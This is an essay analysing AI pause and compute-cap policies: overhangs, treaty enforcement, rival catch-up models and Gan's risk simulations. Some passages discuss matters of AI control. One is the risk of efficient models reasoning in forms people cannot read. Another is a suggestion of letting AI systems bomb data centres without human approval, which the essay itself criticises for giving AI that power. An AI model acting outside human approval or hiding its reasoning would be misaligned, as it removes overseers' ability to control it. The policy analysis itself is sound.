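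*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out what would have to be true for a limit on training compute to cause a rush later. The paper defines an overhang as how far leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if allowed, especially by training on more compute. Such an overhang causes trouble only if developers suddenly escape the limit and can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

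After a year's pause, Gan's takeoff would end in month 30 if progress resumed at the old rate, or in month 18, as it would have without a pause, if developers caught up completely. Gan's answer is month 23.2, a little closer to complete catch-up. AI Impacts says the truth is somewhere between these extremes but doesn't know where. To test readers' intuitions, it asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been.

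It also gives reasons to doubt complete catch-up. Developers learn by building, so a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use them, which all help developers make further progress. A company that has sold the same model for three years will have missed some of these gains.

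How a limit ends matters as much. It could expire on a fixed date, lapse when some condition is met, or be repealed or struck down in court. AI Impacts mentions a "Sputnik moment", in which a foreign rival's success makes a government suddenly abandon restraint. It advises planning for the end when designing the limit, for example by raising a ceiling gradually.

A more basic objection is that fewer chips might accumulate than the argument assumes, because a pause would also weaken demand for them. Chipmakers build factories because they expect to sell the chips, and frontier developers are among their most eager customers. If those customers could no longer train bigger models, investors would put less into factories and new designs, and fewer engineers would enter the field.

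This could change the result a lot. Suppose a pause cut the growth of compute to 43% a year, roughly what falling prices alone would give a buyer with a fixed budget, and that normal growth returned when the pause ended. In Gan's model, the takeoff after a 12-month pause would take about 16 months instead of 11.2 and end ten months late instead of five. If the stock of chips didn't grow at all during the pause, the takeoff would take the full 18 months.

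How much demand would fall depends on the kind of pause and how long people expect it to last. Companies have already committed money to factories and data centres, and a pause of a few months would barely affect those plans. Running existing models for customers takes a great many chips, as do robots and video games. If developers can't get enough chips now, a fall in demand might shorten the wait without reducing production. After five or ten years of credible restraint, investment could change substantially. But letting companies keep selling AI services, which makes a pause affordable, also gives them a reason to keep buying the chips that make up the overhang.

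The historical evidence is inconclusive. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched other technologies for overhangs, cases in which a pause led to unusually fast progress afterwards, and concluded that they are uncommon. The land speed record showed a partial, temporary one, but few people had put much effort into that technology.

Critics cited the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example of rapid growth after a period of restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly ended battleship construction, and the limits lapsed in 1936. Within a decade the United States had an enormous fleet. By one count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, its carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Engineers had kept improving aircraft during the years of restraint, so the new carriers could do far more than earlier ones.

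Heninger looked at figures for total naval tonnage and found something like an overhang for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. After talking to a naval-history blogger, he decided the figures were too unreliable to use. They mixed warships with supply ships, and in places they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The blogger also objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have had thirty of them in 1945 without the war.

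That objection is right about what caused the naval build-up, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a war or crisis is one of the likelier reasons for an AI pause to collapse. Governments would then have surplus chips and a strong motive to use them. Heninger's search also has a limit that more searching could not fix. A good comparison would need a technology with an input like training compute that grew until something outside the field caused a pause. AI Impacts doubts that such a case exists, so overhangs may be rare mostly because pauses are rare.

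### Building chips that a rival can destroy

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself, while chip production continued. In its later proposals for domestic regulation, the group warns that such an agreement could leave a lot of compute that isn't being used to advance capabilities, and so cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less of a problem for restraint by the United States alone, which could probably last only about a year before China caught up.

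At Gan's growth rate, a developer that pauses for a year restarts with four times the compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a largely sympathetic critique from another research group, calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. On that basis, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Under Gan's square root, each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about three times as fast, so the same takeoff would still last only about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040.

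Forethought adds that a shortage of compute might prevent a runaway takeoff altogether if nobody paused, a possibility that Gan's model leaves out. The surplus built up during a pause would then make a runaway takeoff possible, not just faster. Somebody who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely without a pause has little to lose from this, because a faster takeoff can hardly make things worse. The surplus is a much greater concern for somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks that scarce compute is keeping it down.

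Plan A would make the new compute easy to destroy. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, each side would hold kill switches for data centres that the other built after the agreement. The countries could also put those data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Forethought describes how a switch might work. American chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose their new data centres and be left with roughly the chips they had before it.

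This attempts to make a pause reversible through engineering, and it might deter cheating. Forethought doubts that it would work when needed. If a takeoff can finish in days, inspectors would have to notice a violation and governments respond to it almost at once. The cheating side could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. Destroying chips would return compute to its earlier level, but people would keep what they had learned about using it.

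Forethought worries most that the injured side would choose not to retaliate. If it destroyed the cheat's data centres, it would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter punishment. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because under Plan A it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides fell back on their stored chips.

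Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon replace what it had lost, and one that kept its robots could rebuild the factories. Forethought concludes that the two sides would have to destroy most of the physical economy. It suggests that, as the overhang grows, they might hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems that could bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI systems the power to destroy much of the economy, when the threat is meant to keep AI under human control.

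Its preferred alternative is to stop adding compute and let capabilities advance slowly through better methods. The main drawback is that progress from extra compute is probably safer. With more compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient models might reason in a form people can't follow. Secret projects can also get hold of new methods more easily than chips. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

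It recommends limiting chips first because that is easier to reverse. If researchers found they couldn't trust the more efficient models, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take a while. If governments built the data centres first and then found they couldn't detect cheating in time, they would have to persuade their citizens to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

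## Methods that improve during a pause

Forethought's proposal to limit chips first would leave researchers free to look for better methods, such as model designs, training procedures or datasets that get more capability out of the same compute. An *algorithmic overhang* is a stock of these methods that builds up unused during restraint.

Ideas are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count and governments can switch off or destroy. Researchers can find ideas in small experiments or work them out on paper, and ideas spread. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017. Its inventors ran the experiments in the original paper on a single machine with eight chips, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that those experiments took 4 × 10^19 operations.

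### What each kind of restraint leaves running

A cap on the size of training runs allows any research that stays below it. The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow AI's contribution but let human researchers continue. Its simplest pause, in which all compute goes to serving customers, would stop frontier training, but people could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile training data.

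Efficiency gains and stockpiled data would both matter when the pause ended. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so a company that has automated its research would restart with twice the workforce. A company could stockpile data by having a customer use its model to write practice problems, then buying them from the customer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, with auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. Safety research can also advance capabilities. In its projections, the group assumes that spending 25% of compute on published safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research would.

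### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. It estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. It also estimates that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. Frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so on these figures freezing the size of training runs would leave more than half the usual pace of progress.

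In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led that work, gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate includes improvements to the later stages of training. Ho also led the 2024 study behind the commonly quoted figure of threefold a year, so these three estimates are less independent than they look.

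The rate at which AI gets cheaper to use doesn't show how quickly a cap on training compute would become less effective. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but cheaper chips, more efficient ways of running models and competition between sellers contribute to that fall along with better training methods. The rate also varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

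### Whether methods need large experiments

If better methods depend on large amounts of compute, a compute pause slows their development too. The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the best-known improvements on small models and added published estimates for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

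Most of the remaining efficiency gains seem to appear only in large training runs. An LSTM (an older design for language models) needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. In all, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. But these estimates depend on a bold extrapolation from LSTMs trained with less than 10^17 operations to runs over 100,000 times larger.

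Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They trained small models using the public designs and datasets of different years, and found that efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better model designs for 3.7-fold. They think the newer designs mainly helped by making very large training runs workable, which they couldn't measure with small models.

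Barnett's evidence seems to conflict with this. Of 36 innovations used in two leading open models, about half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow methods dramatically. The count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later checking that an idea still helps in a large model, so it understates the compute the innovations required. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

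The findings are easier to reconcile if discovering a method is often cheap but benefiting from it takes scale, as with the Transformer. A compute cap would then hide progress without stopping it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. If T is compute and A is the quality of methods, capability is

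C = T × min(A, T).

Suppose a pause starts with compute T = 10 and A = 8, so capability is T × A = 80. Researchers raise A to 20 during the pause, but capability stops at 100. If the pause then ends and compute doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400. With the old methods it would have reached only 160. Anyone watching capability during the pause would have seen it level off and might have concluded that progress had stopped because of the pause.

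That is the pessimistic reading. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may also fail to notice a good method if they can't test it at scale, in which case A would rise more slowly. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that methods have favoured large training runs because developers kept making training runs larger. If compute became scarce, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that need less of it.

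AI may also change how fast methods improve during a pause by doing more of the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models of how research works. In one, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce compute. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models, they hardly can. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed and note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. They also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The measured rates of progress come mostly from years when people did nearly all of this work. Methods could therefore improve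 faster than those rates suggest under a compute cap that left AI free to do research.

### A cap that has to keep falling

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this problem seriously in the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They and their co-author Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval.

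Suppose efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume. After three years, a training run at the cap can produce a model that would have needed 27 times the cap (3 × 3 × 3) at the start. If a model at that level is dangerous, developers can build it legally. To keep the best permitted model no more capable than it was at the start, governments would have to cut the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level, or about 3.7 × 10^22 operations.

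A lower cap is harder to enforce because more people have enough chips to break it. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in around a week, so a run of 10^24 would take nearly two years. The table shows the effect of three years of better methods under different estimates of progress.

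| Efficiency gain per year | Cap needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to match the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (small-scale experiments) | 2.6 × 10^23 | 26 weeks |
| 2.1× (extrapolation to 2023 scale) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 11 weeks |
| 3× (the treaty's assumption) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 days |
| 6× (benchmark comparison) | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^21 | 17 hours |

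The upper rows are probably more accurate under a strict cap, since developers couldn't use methods that help only in larger runs. Even so, a secret project that would have taken two years would take six months or less. If methods improve threefold a year, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that no tolerable inspection system would last more than a few years.

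Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 study, the Transformer produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve, so a cap designed to fall could stay where it was if either country disagreed about the danger.

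Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. The gap might widen during a pause, because small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones and there would be no new large models.

### Banning the research

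Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training. Their treaty would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across small clusters, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and the design of more efficient chips. Officials would allow some of this work to continue under monitoring and ban anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would be exempt.

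To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed, and such an approach might need so little compute that the limits on chips would no longer matter.

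A research ban would severely restrict free inquiry. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody produces it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The AI Futures Project thinks most AI research probably mixes safety with capabilities, so officials who interpreted the ban broadly would also stop some of the safety work that the pause was meant to allow.

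A successful ban could create a different danger, a faster takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of investment, better hardware and better software, and assumes that takeoff begins at a fixed total. If governments hold back software while hardware keeps improving, the world reaches that total with more compute and more easy software improvements left to find. AI systems doing research could then find them very quickly. The model's numbers are largely arbitrary, but its logic is sound as long as compute keeps growing. This is a strong reason to limit chips as well as research, and the draft treaty would allow governments to cap annual chip production.

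### Limiting chips and tolerating better methods

Governments could instead leave research alone and restrict the supply of chips, accepting that capabilities will still rise slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined gain is about 12-fold a year. With training compute frozen, better methods alone would take about 2.3 years to deliver that 12-fold gain. If the freeze also slowed efficiency growth to the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured, they would take about 5.6 years. Ten years of frozen compute would therefore bring about two to four and a half years of ordinary progress.

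That is a lot of extra time, and governments wouldn't have to police what people think about. But everybody who uses AI would be worse off, because the same chips serve customers. For this reason, Scher and colleagues decided against banning chip production outright. Existing chips would also remain, and better methods would make each of them more dangerous. Barnett expects that scarcity might push researchers towards methods that need less compute, which are the most useful to somebody evading the limits.

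### What nobody can take back

Governments can reopen a chip factory, raise a cap or repeal a ban on research, but they cannot make people forget a method once it has spread. This is only partly a drawback of pausing, because researchers would have learned the same things without a pause, probably sooner.

Without a pause, a company tries a few new methods in its next model and finds out within months how they behave. After a long pause, the first large training run could combine several years of methods that nobody has tried together at that scale. If compute quadruples and efficiency triples during a one-year pause, a developer restarts with the equivalent of 12 times the compute it had before. Regulators could make developers introduce the new methods gradually, but only if regulators kept control of the chips after the pause ended.

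Data may be easier to control than ideas, because a stockpiled dataset is a set of files that a company can seal or delete while an auditor watches. If Patel and Han are right that better data has produced most of the gains, sealing or deleting the dataset would remove a good part of the overhang, although the people who built it would still know how to make another.

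## How rivals catch up while a leader waits

Better methods also reach developers who never agreed to wait. The chance that one of them builds the system first (q in the worked example) depends mostly on how long the careful developer waits and how long its rivals need to catch up.

### How far behind the rivals are

Most of the public evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days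 behind.

These figures measure the *raw lead*, which is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

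The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

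The shorter estimates may understate the lead for two reasons. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private data, but only four to six months on public ones. Leading companies also have better models than the ones they sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so it is hard to say how much this adds to the lead.

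Estimates of the gap can differ even for a single model. By Raschka's method, China's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in the summer. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and guessed six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

None of these studies measures China's position directly, although the best open models are mostly Chinese. The AI Futures Project thinks America's raw lead over China is about four to eight months, while Amodei puts it at six to twelve. Six months is probably the best single estimate because it fits both ranges and the cybersecurity results, but it is still a judgement.

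### What a month of lead covers

A six-month lead matters more when AI is improving quickly. The evaluator METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, one year of that progress would have taken about two years. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

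KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that this estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than open-ended ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Anthropic's employees thought that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated, or most of the gain in individual productivity does not lead to faster progress on models.

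At 1.9 times the old rate, six months of progress covers what used to take more than 11 months. So a rival can be fewer months behind than before and still be further behind in capability. If it was ten months behind a year ago and is six months behind now, the capability gap has grown by about 14%. Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models, "but the months are denser now".

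When each month brings more progress, the leader also gives up more for each month it waits. Whether the faster pace gives it more time before rivals catch up depends on whether they have sped up too, and METR assessed only Anthropic.

### From raw lead to catch-up time

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, twice the six-month midpoint of its range for the raw lead. This seems odd at first, because China has been roughly keeping pace and so should cover six months of American progress in about six months.

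Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the difference by *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge to followers through publication, imitation, theft or training on the leader's outputs (known as distillation). A follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining capability gap G each month. Once the leader stops, the gap therefore shrinks at the rate

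dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was gaining a + δG₀ a month, so its raw lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. If there is any diffusion, catching up always takes longer than this, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and must rely more on its own progress.

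If the gap is 100 units, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the formula gives a δ of about 13.3% a month and an a of about 3.4 units a month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

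The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and then needs another six for the rest.

Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, rather than deriving the 12 months from evidence about China. Gan then works backwards to find how much diffusion these figures imply. At constant speeds, diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress. That share would be 94% if the raw lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. In the full model, where compute keeps growing and better models speed up research, the share is 81%.

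Anyone who believes in the year of breathing room must also believe that China gets most of its progress from the United States, but nobody has measured whether it does. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. That is not strong support for an 81% share, though it doesn't refute it either, since published research and imitation also count as diffusion.

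The catch-up time depends heavily on the share of a rival's progress that comes from diffusion. If a rival six months behind owed only 41% of its progress to diffusion and made up the difference with its own research, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of 7.6 months. With no diffusion, it would be six months. A rival with no diffusion but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lead because compute has grown since the leader did the same research, so the rival can do it faster.

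American companies are closer to this last case than China is. By the same formula, a competitor three months behind with equal compute would catch up in about 2.6 months during a takeoff. Anthropic has postponed its next model by six weeks, which would use up more than half of that time.

If faster progress has doubled the gap in the table to 200 units and nothing has changed for the follower, it needs 16.4 months to catch up instead of 12. But if the follower's research has also doubled in speed, it still needs only 12. A leader therefore shouldn't count on its own acceleration to give it more time, particularly when its rivals can also use AI to speed up their research.

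### How slow a leader can go

Pacing is less drastic than a pause, and a leader can slow down a lot without losing first place. If it advances at a speed v instead of stopping, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − a − δG

and moves towards (v − a)/δ. As long as v is at least a, the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller than a, the follower overtakes eventually, unless the leader finishes first. In short, the leader must go at least as fast as the follower could go on its own.

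In the example, the leader was advancing by 16.7 units a month, and the threshold is 3.4, about a fifth of that. In Gan's full model, the threshold is lower, at about 13% of full speed. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader could reach that speed with less than 2% of its usual research compute. It would then devote 0.86% of all its chips to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

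Restraint still weakens a leader's position, even if no rival overtakes it. Suppose the leader in the example halves its speed. It stays ahead indefinitely, but the gap shrinks from 100 units towards 37, and the catch-up time shrinks from 12 months towards less than seven. The leader loses much of the room it had for a later pause, when the models would be more dangerous and a pause might be more useful.

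Going close to the threshold also takes a long time. In the full model, a leader that puts 0.85% of its compute into capability research needs almost 47 months to complete a takeoff that would otherwise have taken 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. In another simulation, a leader that puts 0.5% into capability research and 25% into safety loses its lead after about 20 months.

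### Restraint while a rival keeps racing

Staying ahead matters only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan simulates a takeoff in which the follower never slows down and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The follower's models can also cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 80% when both race, compared with 75% for the leader alone.

The table shows how different kinds of restraint by the leader change this. Every column except the last assumes the danger ends as soon as either side completes its takeoff.

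| What the leader does | Risk from the leader | Risk from the follower | Total | Total if both sides finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and studies safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capabilities and 25% on safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
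| Keeps full speed and moves compute from customers to safety | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |

The 12-month pause, the longest the leader can take before the follower overtakes it, lowers the risk from 80% to 29%. The leader waits while its AI models are relatively safe, moves its research compute to safety, and restarts with four times as many chips. The follower spends part of that year at a capability level that counts as harmless in the model.

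The risk ceiling and the ban on newer models for research do the opposite. They lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively if nobody else is racing, but raise the total risk to 97% and 87% if there is a rival. A ceiling hardly affects the leader early on, when its models are weak, and slows it sharply just before the end. The follower, which has learned much less about controlling its models, can then catch up when both sides have extremely capable ones. As a result, two very dangerous projects run at once for longer than if the leader had kept going.

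This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed both rules. The group considers a risk ceiling the best of its options and wants most of the extra time to come late in a takeoff. Late restraint still makes sense if everybody takes part, but if only the leader slows down, the extra months it spends with smart models also give a less careful rival more time to copy them. The group does say that a ceiling should loosen if China speeds up, and a regulator who loosened it in time might avoid the worst of the problem.

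Slowing down more is not always safer. Suppose the leader holds capability research to a constant share of its compute and does its usual amount of safety research. If it had no rival, the best share would be 0.06%, and the risk would be 6%. But at that share, a rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. The best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, about forty times higher, and it raises the risk to 57%. The risk is also 57% if the leader does more safety research without slowing down at all.

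The encouraging numbers all assume that the leader, once it finishes, can end the danger from the follower. Gan suggests that the leader might do this through a defensive intervention, which presumably means persuading or forcing the rival to stop. If it can't, and the follower completes its own takeoff, the 12-month pause leaves the risk at 94%, only slightly below the 99% of an all-out race. The ranking also changes, with the slowest policy in the table now doing best, at 67%, because the follower has less to copy and more time to study safety before its models become dangerous. Anyone who wants the leader to pause and then win should therefore be able to explain how its win would stop everyone else.

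The speed of the takeoff also matters. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the race would carry an 87% risk. The best pause would start at about month 15 and reduce the risk to 49%.

### Giving followers less to copy

Most of the follower's progress in this scenario comes from the leader, so the leader can gain time by leaking less. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The risk after a 12-month pause falls from 29% to 25%, and if the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, it falls to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and the longer pause this allows lowers the risk to 24%.

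Less diffusion gives the leader more time here because the rival's own research doesn't improve to compensate. In the earlier comparison, the rival that relied less on diffusion caught up sooner because its own research was better.

Whether secrecy or chip controls would help more depends on the raw lead. With a catch-up time of 12 months and a raw lead of six, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead is four months, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and the cut in research only 0.4. If it is eight, these figures swap. The disagreement over whether to concentrate on security or on chips is therefore partly about the size of the raw lead, which current estimates can't determine precisely. Gan also leaves out what either policy would cost and whether it would work.

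Restraint reduces copying. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The formula already includes part of this effect, because diffusion shrinks as the gap does. The group also argues that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so racing to superhuman AI could mean that China gets it almost immediately afterwards. If the companies slowed down and hurried to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered.

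That seems right about theft, which Gan's smooth diffusion represents poorly. A spy who copies the leader's best model closes the whole gap in an afternoon, however large the lead was. A two-month delay that prevented such a theft would be well worth it. But the delay helps only if companies use it to improve their security, and improve it faster than foreign intelligence services improve their methods.

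Secrecy that protects a lead also makes outside oversight harder. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including much of the evidence on what was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL reports. The worry is fair, because a lead shrinks as rivals learn the leader's methods. But McCandlish also conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. When a company discloses less, outsiders have to rely more on its own account of how dangerous its progress is.

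Companies should also want some of their knowledge to spread. Gan finds that if both sides finish their takeoffs, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk, which falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. No other change to the unilateral pause makes as much difference when both sides finish. Ideally, companies would publish safety research and keep everything else secret, but the two are hard to separate in practice. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the work done with compute reserved for safety, but let them withhold code that would reveal how their models are built.

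### Whether a year is enough

Even if the United States can wait 12 months, it still has to learn enough in that time to make AI safe. In Gan's earlier paper, on risk ceilings and deadlines, a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly hazard and a 12-month limit on delay only if safety research was productive enough.

The minimum depends on how quickly safety knowledge, S, can build up. Hazard is proportional to e^(−S), so to achieve the 57-fold reduction needed for the final model, S must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. In the scenario, a developer that devotes its usual 5% of compute to safety adds 0.086 to S each month, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Devoting all its compute to safety, 20 times as much, makes S grow only about 2.7 times as fast because of diminishing returns. S can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

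The developer has 30 months, so if safety research is less than about 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy. This test is generous because it assumes the developer can put every chip into safety for all 30 months and still finish the takeoff.

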